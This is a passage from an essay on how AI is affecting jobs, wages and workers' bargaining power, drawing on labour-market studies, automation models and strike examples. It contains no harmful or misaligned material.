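This pattern is hard to reconcile with a rapid spread of pointless office jobs. If managers wanted staff for show, or politicians were pressing companies to keep people in work, junior employees would be the cheapest to add. Instead, companies are hiring fewer of them in the very occupations where AI can do most of the work.

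### Why graduates are not all unemployed

Young people who cannot get the jobs they trained for do not necessarily become unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first when enough employers used AI for an effect to show. They used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because so many people finish university at once. A fair test therefore has to compare one summer with earlier summers.

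They found no spike compared with the previous four years. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. For example, if unemployment rose by 1 point among recent graduates and 0.7 points among older ones, only 0.3 points would need an explanation specific to people starting out. This method, called **difference-in-differences**, removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally. It showed no significant increase for recent graduates.

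The result also did not change when Fairlie and Wu added people who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Adding them raised the unemployment rate of recent graduates by nearly 2 percentage points, but it did so in earlier summers too. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where people can work remotely. AI could be the cause, since remote work is mostly done on computers, but employers can also send such work to countries where wages are lower.

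The household survey and the payroll records can both be right. A graduate who fails to find a programming job may become a sales representative or work in a hospital. She is then not counted in the exposed occupations or among the unemployed. The payroll data do show employment of young workers growing in less exposed occupations. The household survey may also be too small to detect a modest effect, since it covers about 60,000 households a month and only a small fraction include a recent graduate.

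Even so, new graduates face their most challenging job market in years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, which reports that their unemployment rate reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026. The Bureau's October figure for all American graduates aged 25 and over was 2.6 per cent. A rate can be high without having jumped in one particular summer, and both sets of results fit a slow deterioration over several years better than a sudden AI shock.

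### AI or interest rates

Economists disagree about how much of this deterioration AI has caused. The main rival explanation is that technology companies hired large numbers of programmers and other office workers during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap. When interest rates began to rise in 2022, those companies had too many staff and less money for new projects. They would have hired fewer beginners even without ChatGPT, and many of those beginners would have been in occupations exposed to AI.

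The timing of the fall in job advertisements supports this explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think the timing matches the rise in interest rates better than the arrival of language models. Frank and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

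Brynjolfsson and colleagues have three good replies. The gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, so a later fall below that position can't just be the end of a hiring boom.

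The researchers also found that the gap shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires. Perhaps something unrelated to AI has reduced the demand for graduates, or perhaps graduates are affected because their knowledge is the kind that AI reproduces best. The researchers can't separate these explanations with the data they have. The gap is also larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys, and its size depends heavily on how the researchers account for each firm's overall hiring. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

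Interest rates probably explain the start of the decline better than AI does, but AI better explains why the gap kept growing in 2025 and 2026. Nobody has shown how much of the 19 per cent each accounts for.

Semafor cites a study by Ramp, a company that sells corporate payment cards and software, which found that firms' workforces grew by 10.2 per cent in the two years after they adopted AI. Entry-level employment grew even more. This is evidence that not every firm buys AI to cut staff. However, comparing firms that use AI with those that don't can be misleading. A firm with plenty of customers is more likely both to buy new software and to hire, so the growth may have had little to do with AI. A firm that uses AI well may also take customers from a rival, which then hires fewer people, and a study of the first firm would not measure this.

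Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had hardly changed pay or hours in Denmark, which agrees with the American result for workers of all ages. Their study is weaker evidence about beginners, because the survey covered people who already had a job, not applicants whom employers turned down. The data also end in December 2024, so they cannot show whether Danish employers have since become as reluctant to hire young staff as American ones.

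### Wages, hours and output

The average American hourly wage bought about 0.7 per cent less in November 2026 than a year earlier, because prices rose by 3.7 per cent and pay by only 3 per cent. This fall is weak evidence about AI. We would expect it if machines were making workers less valuable, but it also happens whenever inflation rises faster than employers adjust pay.

Comparing occupations should be more informative, but the studies conflict. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 for the investment company Apollo. They report a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people use Claude most, and no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found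 the adjustment in employment and hardly any in base pay.

The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which an employer can cut more quietly than a salary. An occupation's average wage can also fall when its best-paid members leave, even if nobody takes a pay cut. Oddly, Apollo found a decline of 24.3 per cent for service workers but no significant effect for top earners. Few low-paid service occupations can be among the heaviest users of Claude, so that estimate presumably depends on a small number of them. The payroll study has far more detailed data, so its finding on pay deserves more weight.

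If Apollo is right, though, that matters for the forecasts. Employers being able to pay less for the same work because a machine is available would be an early sign that workers were becoming unnecessary, and it would appear while unemployment was still low.

The Bureau's monthly figures also show that total hours worked in American private firms rose by 1.3 per cent in the year to October 2026, and the total wage bill rose by 4.5 per cent. Private firms therefore needed, or at least paid for, slightly more human work than a year earlier. Output per hour rose only if output grew by more than 1.3 per cent. If output grew by 3 per cent, for example, each hour of work produced about 1.7 per cent more.

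The wage bill can also be used to track labour's share of income. If the income of private firms grew by more than 4.5 per cent before inflation, the share that went to wages fell. That would fit the forecast that workers will become unnecessary, but one year is too short to prove much. The American labour share has been falling since the early 2000s, long before employers had language models, so a further small decline could be a continuation of that trend.

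### New jobs from building AI

Some of the new work comes from building AI. American manufacturers added 101,000 jobs between December 2025 and October 2026, and 7,000 of the jobs added in October were in computers and electronics. Rainey credits investment in AI for some of the continued growth in November, when manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs and construction 8,000. These jobs are useful by the employer's test, because data centres can't be built without electricians.

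Data centres create few jobs for the money spent on them. OpenAI's *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025) estimates that a very large campus, using 5 gigawatts of power, would cost about $100 billion. It would create roughly 14,000 construction jobs, which would end when the campus was built, and about 4,000 permanent jobs. That is $25 million for each permanent job. Replacing the 700,000 white-collar jobs lost since April 2023 with permanent data-centre jobs would take 175 such campuses and cost $17.5 trillion. This calculation leaves out the many more jobs OpenAI expects among local suppliers, but the company wants public support for data centres and has a reason to be generous in its estimates.

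Cheaper services are a more promising source of useful work. Suppose an accountant charges $200 for a tax return that takes two hours, and AI cuts the time to one hour and the price to $100. If the number of customers stays the same, half of the accountants' work disappears. If it triples because more people can afford the service, there is 50 per cent more work than before. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives this as one reason an occupation can grow even when AI does many of its tasks. Others are that customers may want to deal with a person and that institutions may need someone to be accountable. The 4 per cent growth in the most exposed occupations shows that exposed occupations do not always decline, but it doesn't show which of these reasons is responsible.

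Official statistics will probably be slow to record new kinds of work. According to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* (2026), standard data can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies. Someone who spends the day directing AI agents may still appear in the figures as a software developer or an office manager. Some occupations that look stable in the figures could therefore include new work, which might be useful or pointless.

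### What the figures imply for the forecasts

The decline in office employment is evidence against a rise in the number of pointless office jobs. For their number to have risen since April 2023, employers would have had to cut more than 700,000 useful white-collar jobs while adding pointless ones. That is possible in a badly run company but unlikely across a whole economy, especially when employers have cut back on hiring beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI.

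The share of jobs that are pointless can rise even if their number does not. If an office of 100 people has 10 who do nothing useful, and it replaces 20 of the useful workers with AI but keeps the other 10, the pointless share rises from 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Useless work can also spread within the jobs that remain. Neither change would appear in employment figures.

So far, low unemployment is evidence against the idea that AI is making workers unnecessary. In October 2026, 163.6 million Americans had a job, and private employers paid an average of $38 an hour. The hiring data make it less plausible that many of these people are already unnecessary and that their employers are keeping them on out of caution or kindness. Employers have become choosier about 23-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI but were still adding staff in less exposed ones, so they are evidently paying attention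 to whether they need people.

These figures best fit a period of adjustment in which AI has begun to remove some junior office work while other employers keep finding uses for people. They could also reflect the early part of a much larger decline. If AI learns the tacit knowledge that now protects experienced workers, the gap that has opened at ages 22 to 25 should start to appear among people in their thirties and forties. That would be a more important warning than another bad month for total employment.

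### Data that would measure usefulness

No employment statistic measures whether work is useful. The Bureau counts a person as employed if he or she did any paid work in the survey week, so a clerk whose job is unnecessary counts the same as an electrician. Productivity figures don't measure usefulness either, because they are based on whatever customers pay for. If two companies spend $50,000 on a legal dispute over a licence, they add to the legal industry's measured output, even if a tenth of the effort would have led to the same decision.

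Measuring a job's usefulness to an employer requires records of what happens when nobody does it. Suppose an insurance company has 200 similar teams that settle claims, and it leaves one post empty for six months in 50 of them, chosen at random. If those teams settle just as many claims, with no more mistakes and no longer hours for the remaining staff, the posts were pointless to the employer. A 10 per cent fall in claims settled would show that the posts contributed something. Random choice matters because managers would otherwise leave the least useful posts empty, which would make the rest look more dispensable than they are. Six months may be too short to reveal the value of work that prevents rare disasters.

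Usefulness to society is harder to measure, because it often depends on what rivals do. A court could limit the length of both sides' filings in randomly selected cases, then check whether judges reach similar verdicts and whether appeals become more common. If the cases with shorter filings turn out just as well, the extra pages benefited only the people who charged for them. Repeated surveys of workers would still help, as a cheap way to decide where to run such tests.

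To tell whether AI is making workers unnecessary, we need different evidence, on what happens to people after a machine takes over their work. If they soon find jobs at similar pay, other employers still need them. If each year's displaced workers take longer to find a job and earn less in it than the previous year's, even when the economy is growing, people are becoming less valuable to production. Countries that link tax records to employers, as Denmark does, could start publishing these figures well before 2031.

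## When people would stop being needed for production

Someone who loses a job to a machine can find another at similar pay as long as employers have other work that people do more cheaply than machines. That work could run out if machines learn to do it, or if machines that can already do it become cheap enough to use.

### Dividing production into tasks

Economists usually study automation by dividing production into tasks and assuming that employers give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A hotel, for example, has to take bookings, set prices, clean rooms and calm angry guests. Software that takes the bookings changes the receptionist's job but does not necessarily end it.

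Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes little computing, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. Korinek and Suh also assume that tasks complement each other, so that doing more of one doesn't make up for neglecting another, just as a hotel can't make up for dirty rooms by answering the phone faster.

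Under these assumptions, automation raises wages by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The table shows the results of Korinek and Suh's formula for one of their examples, in which tasks are strong complements and the economy has enough capital to do ten times as much work as its whole workforce. Output and wages both start at 1.

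| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Workers receive nearly all the gains at first, because their time limits output. Then wages fall by 85 per cent while machines become able to do only another 8 per cent of tasks. So few tasks now require a person that some workers have to compete with machines for the rest, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. The wage returns to where it started, although output is 11 times as high. If the real economy works anything like this, years of rising wages would not show that workers are safe.

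The more machines there are, the more tasks must be automated before wages reach their lowest level. With ten times as much capital as labour, this happens when ten-elevenths of all tasks, or 91 per cent, are automated. With a hundred times as much, it happens at 99 per cent. Building more machines therefore helps workers as long as some tasks still need a person, and Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

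Whether wages eventually collapse depends partly on whether the complexity of tasks has an upper limit. In Korinek and Suh's first case, it has no limit, so there are always tasks that machines cannot do. Wages can then rise forever if enough difficult tasks remain. If too few remain, wages eventually collapse even though automation never finishes. In the second case, complexity has a limit because the human brain has a finite capacity. Once machines can do the most complex task a person can do, wages collapse, however much capital people have saved.

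Korinek and Suh simulate the second case with full automation after 20 years and after five. They based these assumptions on an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. Counting from then, full automation would arrive between 2028 and 2043. In another simulation, a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, leaves many harder tasks untouched. Wages collapse in that one too, but recover once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again.

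The limited case seems more plausible in the long run, because human brains have limited capacity. This case also weakens the argument from history that new kinds of work always appear. Korinek and Suh note that a new job usually combines basic tasks that people have always done. For example, someone who writes instructions for AI systems decides what the result should be, writes a request, reads the answer and judges whether it is good enough. A machine that could do all such basic tasks could also do the next new job as soon as it appeared. But a society could reserve some tasks for people, such as the work of judges and preachers, and Korinek and Suh find that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

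Their main model has one kind of worker, who can move to any task that still needs doing. When they allow for different skills, a shrinking group of workers earns more and more while most lose out. They also assume that the pace of automation doesn't depend on wages. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, doubts this, because high wages give companies a reason to automate the work that people still do. Labour's share could then fall even if the supply of difficult tasks never ran out.

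### What comparative advantage does for wages

A person can earn a living even if machines are better at everything, because of **comparative advantage**, the principle that a less capable producer can still trade profitably by doing what it is least bad at. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith uses this principle to suggest that well-paid jobs could survive.

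Suppose that in an hour, a machine can produce either $1,000 worth of designs or ten sets of accounts. A bookkeeper can produce either $10 worth of designs or one set of accounts in the same time, so the machine is 100 times as productive as she is at design but only ten times as productive at accounts. If machines are scarce, using one for an hour of accounts means giving up $1,000 worth of designs, so each set costs $100. She can therefore charge up to $100 an hour for accounts, even though the machine is much better at them.

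Now suppose that anyone can supply another hour of machine time for $20, the cost of the chips and electricity. Owners will add machines until the extra designs are worth only $20 an hour. A set of accounts then costs $2, and nobody will pay the bookkeeper more than that. She would earn $20 for a ten-hour day, which is below subsistence if food and rent cost her $40 a day.

If the cost of machine time then halves every year, her highest possible wage halves with it.

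| | Cost of an hour of machine time | Highest wage for an hour of bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| At first | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| After one year | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| After two years | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| After three years | $2.50 | $0.25 |

Her comparative advantage hasn't changed, because the machine is still only ten times as good at accounts. Comparative advantage determines which work she should do, but it doesn't guarantee what that work will pay. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* compares people in this position to horses, which still have some uses in entertainment but are far fewer than before the car.

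A ceiling on wages has no effect until it falls below what people already earn. If the computing needed to do an hour of somebody's work costs $304, and that cost halves every year, the ceiling will fall to $38, the average hourly pay in American private firms, in three years. Two years later it will be $9.50. The same rate of progress can therefore leave one worker's pay unaffected for years while another can no longer earn a living.

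Nobody knows whether costs will keep halving. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, that the amount of processing a dollar buys grew by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms have helped much more. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as using 22,000 times more computing in training would have, roughly a threefold gain every year. But demand also affects the price of computing, because an hour on the same chip becomes more valuable as models improve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell that the H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier.

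Restrepo does not expect the ceiling to reach zero, because he assumes that every task will always need some minimum amount of computing. He also explains why comparative advantage doesn't reserve any essential work for people. Suppose only human engineers produced energy. As the number of machines grew and the number of engineers did not, a shortage of energy would eventually limit all other production. It would then be worth using machines to produce energy too, even if they were better at other work.

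His argument that workers as a group cannot become poorer relies on a thought experiment in which some of them move to a zone without AI and produce for each other as before. Because they could always do this, they would not accept less in the wider economy. But that option does not help the bookkeeper if a data-centre company can outbid her and her neighbours for the land they would need to grow food. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that wages could fall that far because AGI would replace people in every kind of work, including physical tasks and any new ones.

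### When a worker is more trouble than help

Even a wage of 25 cents is realistic only if involving a person adds no other costs. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, questioned that assumption in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He agrees that comparative advantage would, in principle, leave people employable at some wage. But he points out that companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he thinks adults could become just as unattractive to employers. He expects that letting a human surgeon operate would one day seem as irresponsible as letting a child do it.

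Suppose a machine can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for 25 cents, but checking and correcting her work costs her employer a dollar an hour. Even if she worked for free, she would cost 75 cents an hour more than the machine, so no positive wage would make her worth hiring.

Speed could cause the same problem. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, imagined offices in which AI systems worked so quickly that the delay of waiting for a person would outweigh the value of their help. Trammell similarly told Patel that companies today may avoid automating nine-tenths of a job if the AI would do it badly and spoil the result, and that they may later avoid giving a person the last tenth for the same reason.

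This argument is strongest where many steps depend on each other, as in a factory or a large software project. It is weaker for a hairdresser or a childminder, whose slowness delays nobody else. It also depends on companies having rebuilt their operations around machines, which takes time. But if they did, and a law still required them to keep people in the process, those jobs would fail the employer's test completely, because output would rise if the people left.

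### What work might remain

Economists disagree about what people would do in such an economy, including about how far automation can go. Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, one of the optimists, argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026) that the slowest steps in a process determine its speed. His computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly as much because other parts of the research are still slow.

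If a project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 hours of the work instantly, people still have to do the other ten, and a faster AI would not shorten the project. People who can do that remaining work become more valuable. Jones therefore predicts that workers will have useful jobs and remain highly relevant to the economy. He worries more about mediocre AI, such as a call-centre system that is slightly cheaper than the staff but gives worse answers. The staff lose their jobs and the company saves a little, but customers gain nothing.

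Restrepo also writes about bottlenecks but reaches the opposite conclusion. Bottleneck tasks hold back growth, so they are the ones most worth automating, and machines end up doing all of them. People may keep what he calls supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. Besides hospitality, his examples include literature, customer support and perhaps academic economics. These jobs would be useful to the people who pay for them, but the cost of computing would still cap the wages.

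Restrepo's computing estimates suggest that people could become a very small part of the economy, but that this could be a long way off. He puts one human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, all the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup>, and the long-run limit for computers at 10<sup>54</sup>. (Lichtenberg gives 10<sup>18</sup> for all human brains combined, but in Restrepo's paper it is the upper estimate for one.) On these estimates, eight billion brains together do 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing as all the world's computers. If the computers' total doubled every year, it would catch up in 16 to 23 years. This is a very rough guide, since AI may need much less computing than a brain does for many kinds of work.

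Jones and Restrepo could both be right at different times. Jones's account fits an economy where, as in Korinek and Suh's example, machines can do 80 per cent of tasks and wages are still rising. Restrepo describes what happens once machines can do the remaining tasks too. Jones doubts machines will ever get that far, because nothing in history suggests they could replace all labour. Korinek and Suh's point about new jobs weakens that argument.

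Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, focus more on which tasks a machine takes over than on how many. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could do. Software removed the simpler parts of the accounting clerks' job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people were qualified to do the remaining work, so wages rose by 39 per cent while employment fell by 32 per cent. For inventory clerks, scanners and software removed the difficult parts and left mostly counting and stocking. More people could do the job, so employment grew by 175 per cent and wages fell by 13 per cent.

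Autor and Thompson found the same general pattern in 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Both kinds of clerk still do useful work, though the inventory clerk may find less meaning in it. Autor and Thompson describe two possible long-term futures without choosing between them. In one, people remain relevant as new kinds of expertise appear that nobody can yet imagine. In the other, human labour loses all its scarcity value, and the labour market no longer has a function.

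There is good reason to take seriously the possibility that AI will make workers unnecessary. Older software could only follow rules that a programmer had written down, but AI can learn from examples what people know but cannot explain. Such practical knowledge seems to protect experienced workers now. People who work with AI may also be useful only for a while. In chess, teams of humans and computers briefly beat either alone, until computers became so good that a human partner no longer helped.

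In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, expects spending to move towards the "relational sector", where customers value a service partly because a person provides it. He begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. He argues more broadly that people buy different things as they get richer. American households in the top fifth by income spend 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, but the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Jobs in the relational sector don't have to be all human contact. A doctor, for example, might leave the diagnosis and paperwork to AI but still give the patient the news.

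The kinds of jobs Imas describes are already common. He counts nearly 50 million Americans working in education, care, hospitality and similar services. He also has some evidence from an experiment in which people bid real money for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and of an AI-generated one by 21 per cent. That suggests people see AI products as easy to reproduce, but one experiment with prints is weak evidence of whether they will pay for a human accountant or nurse once a machine is cheaper and better.

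Trammell thinks Imas underestimates how many other things there will be to buy. He imagines a medieval Mongolian economist who foresees great wealth but knows only horses, yurts, yogurt and singers. The economist might predict that people would soon have enough of the first three and spend the rest of their money on singers. But later generations invented other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers is still tiny. Patel added that money can leave the human economy without coming back. A barista who buys machine-made goods pays the owners of machines, who may use the money to build more machines instead of buying coffee.

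Imas accepts that labour's total share of income may fall, and claims only that it will remain substantial. The jobs he predicts would be useful by the employer's test, because a café that replaced its baristas would lose customers. Some of them are less clearly useful by the social test. In another of his experiments, people would pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that others couldn't get it. If part of the price of a handmade suit buys the pleasure of owning what others can't have, that part of the spending is a positional contest, and society would lose little if everyone spent less on it. This does not apply to most care and teaching, which people would want even if everyone had them.

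None of these economists predicts pointless jobs, but most of their models could not produce any, because employers in them never pay a worker more than the work is worth. If a law required the bookkeeper's employer to pay her $15 an hour for work a machine could do for $2, $13 of her hourly pay would be a subsidy, but her job would not be pointless because she would still be producing accounts. It would become pointless only if the machine produced the accounts and her employer kept her on to watch it.

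### What could happen by the end of 2031

AI agents in late 2026 can often complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so they could plausibly do most of the tasks in many office jobs well before the end of 2031. To replace the workers, though, the agents would also have to be reliable and cheaper than the staff, and employers would have to reorganise the work around them.

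The forecasts vary widely. Hinton's range begins before 2031 and ends long after it. Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will have jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but are less certain about 2040 and 2050. Imas told Patel that a recent comparison of economists' labour market forecasts found disagreement in every direction. He said he would rather rely on prediction markets than on individual economists, including himself.

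Benjamin Todd reviewed AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress, which suggests that forecasts of what AI can do should move earlier. Some of the confidence about 2030 may rest on an outdated idea of how quickly AI improves. But forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate how quickly a hospital or a warehouse can change the way it works.

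Physical work will probably take longer to automate. A company can copy a piece of software in seconds, but it has to build, deliver and maintain each robot. Autor and Thompson mention Amazon's plan to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, which they expect to take decades. A small building firm that repairs old houses is likely to take longer, because it lacks Amazon's money and standardised buildings.

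If automation stopped at office work, many people could gain from it. In Korinek and Suh's example, purely mental tasks make up a fifth of all work and machines take over all of them. This would raise wages by about 32 per cent, because the physical tasks that only people could do would become more valuable. The example assumes that displaced office workers can switch to physical work immediately. In practice, the gains would go mainly to people who already do that work, such as plumbers.

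Something like this is happening around data centres. Lichtenberg reports that construction workers on these projects earn an average of about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 per cent more than those on other sites. Restrepo expects such premiums when AI improves in sudden jumps, but he expects them to disappear once machines can do all of a worker's tasks. High pay for electricians therefore shows only that they are needed now.

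Companies can also take a long time to adopt a machine that already works. Imas gave Patel the example of American telephone operators. A machine could already do their work in 1920, but the job took another 20 years to disappear. Many operators found other jobs at lower pay. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for some tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Twenty years of halving would make automation about a million times cheaper, so this can only be true of tasks where automation is extremely expensive for the amount of work it saves. A small bakery, for example, would gain very little from a custom system that saved somebody a few minutes a day.

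AI could spread faster than automatic telephone exchanges did, because offices already have computers and AI agents can help install and adapt the new systems. The table shows how much the speed of adoption matters. It assumes that machines become able to do half of all work more cheaply than people, then replace people in that work at a steady pace.

| When machines can do half of all work more cheaply | Replaced by the end of 2031 if adoption takes 5 years | If it takes 10 years | If it takes 20 years |
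|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 40% of all work | 20% | 10% |
| End of 2029 | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Even in the fastest of these cases, people still do 60 per cent of the work, though losing 40 per cent in four years would be an economic upheaval. For people to do almost none of it by the end of 2031, machines would have to be capable of nearly everything, including physical work, by about 2028. Companies would then have to build and install enough of these machines in three years. That is very unlikely, mainly because of the number of robots needed.

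It is much more likely that by 2031 the cost of replacing people will have fallen below current pay in many office occupations. Some workers in those occupations will still have jobs because their employers have not yet automated them, but employers who know what automation would cost will have less reason to raise their pay.

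## Whether an unneeded job gives its holder any power

If a worker keeps her job only because nobody has automated it yet, she still has an income but can no longer gain much by threatening to leave. In *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, the blogger Borretti argues that this loss of bargaining power deserves more attention than lost income or lost meaning. He thinks a society could have full employment and still be powerless if nobody needed the work.

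### Borretti's condition

Today the powerful need other people. Lorry drivers can halt an economy, soldiers can mutiny, and police can stand aside while a protest topples a government. Borretti thinks this dependence limits how badly rulers can treat everyone else, and that the limit would disappear if AI drove the lorries, did the office work and fought the wars. New jobs in Imas's relational sector would not restore it, Borretti argues, because nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike.

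He reduces the argument to a condition for a group to have power, by which he means a say in the political order of its state:

power ⇔ (violence or work) and coordination

A group needs material leverage, which can be either the ability to use force or the ability to stop work that the state relies on. It also needs to be able to act together. His historical cases fit the condition like this:

| Group | Force | Vital work | Coordination | A say in politics |
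|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed elites | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Medieval peasants | No | Yes | No, because they were poor, illiterate and scattered | No |
| Soviet citizens | No | Yes | No, because of surveillance and censorship | No |
| French citizens today | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People after AI does all vital work | No | No | Doubtful | No |

Serfs in the Russian Empire, his other example of a powerless group, fit the same pattern as the peasants.

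The Soviet case is the hardest for Borretti to explain, because people there could read and had telephones. He doesn't accept that they stayed quiet only because the state would have killed them, since then no dictatorship would ever have liberalised. He concludes that they couldn't coordinate. But if every group that fails to win power is assumed to have lacked coordination, no case could count against his argument.

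Poland is a better test because workers there managed to organise under a similar system. In August 1980, striking shipyard workers in Gdańsk won the right to form an independent union. That supports Borretti. But the government crushed the union with martial law in December 1981, and it did not regain legal status until 1989. Vital work and coordination may therefore not be enough against a state willing to use its army.

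Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population, and that democracy's social contract may stop working if that need disappears.

### A strike test for five jobs

Research on trade unions offers a way to apply the "work" part of the condition to particular jobs. *Power resource theory revisited* (Refslund and Arnholtz, 2022) uses the term **structural power** for workers' ability to interrupt production or distribution. Workers have more of it if their task is vital and the employer can't easily replace them. The table shows what a strike would do in five jobs.

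| Job | What stops | How soon | Who suffers | Can a machine step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock worker | Cargo | At once | Shipping companies, then shops and factories | Yes, but the port has to install it first |
| Nurse | Planned operations, then other care | Within a day or so | Patients and hospitals | Only for part of the work |
| Fitness instructor | Classes | At once | The studio, and its clients a little | Yes, a video will do for many clients |
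| Compliance officer who approves AI decisions | The decisions, if the law requires approval | At once | The company and its customers | Yes, as soon as the law allows |
| Worker in a make-work scheme | Nothing anyone wants | Never | Only the worker, who loses pay | There is nothing to replace |

Dock workers have the most power in this comparison. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockers shut down ocean shipping from Maine to Texas for three days, according to Maritime Professional's *US Port Strike Throws Spotlight on Big Union Foe*. Fortune (2024) reported a J.P. Morgan estimate that such a strike could cost $3.8–4.5 billion a day, though the economy would later recover some of that. The dockers won a promise to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, according to Labor Notes' *Port Strike Ends, Workers Win $24 Wage Increase* (2024).

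The American dockers also used their leverage to preserve it. Fortune (2025) reported that their contract rules out full automation and requires ports to hire new workers when they introduce new technology. Automation is a real threat to their jobs. *China's Automated Ports and the Future of Global Logistics* (2026), a column by Hasan Muhammad, describes East Asian terminals with nobody in the cabs or behind the wheels. The American contract lasts six years and replaced one that expired in September 2024, so the dockers will have to defend these terms again before the end of 2031.

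Nurses have leverage too, but using it is harder on them. Nearly 15,000 nurses walked out of three New York hospital systems in January 2026, and Kriak reports in *From the Picket Line to the Bottom Line* that the last returned after 41 days. The hospitals postponed operations, transferred patients and paid heavily for temporary staff. The nurses' union at NewYork-Presbyterian said it had won raises of more than 12 per cent over three years and its first safeguards on the use of AI, according to Fortune (2026).

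*Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) studied earlier nurses' strikes in New York State and found that deaths in hospital rose by 18.3 per cent among patients admitted during a strike. If 20 in every 1,000 patients would normally die, about 24 would die among those admitted during a strike. Harm on that scale makes a strike a serious threat, but it also gives nurses a strong reason not to strike.

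Borretti's examples of podcasters and craft brewers make the relational sector look weaker than it is, because Imas's list of relational jobs also includes nursing. But a nurse's leverage depends on whether her patients matter to anyone with power. Likewise, a strike by childminders keeps parents at home, which hurts employers only if they need those parents. In an economy that needed few people, carers who went on strike would still be withholding something valuable, but most of the people harmed would be as powerless as the carers.

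A popular fitness instructor may be able to get a raise by threatening to take her clients to another studio. This gives her bargaining power over her employer but no power over a government.

Make-work employees gain no power by refusing to work. If people stop digging a ditch that nobody wants, the government saves their wages. Canadian Pacific's firemen were in a similar position when they went on strike and the trains ran without them. Unneeded workers can still frighten a government by other means. In Borretti's terms, the surplus workers in China's state enterprises had some leverage from the threat of violence but none from their work, and that leverage only delayed the layoffs.

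### What a signature is worth

The compliance officer's position is less clear. Suppose the law requires a person to approve every loan, and a bank has 100 employees who review a million applications a year. If they all stop work, about 4,000 applications pile up every working day. In theory, they can stop the bank's lending as completely as dockers can close a port.

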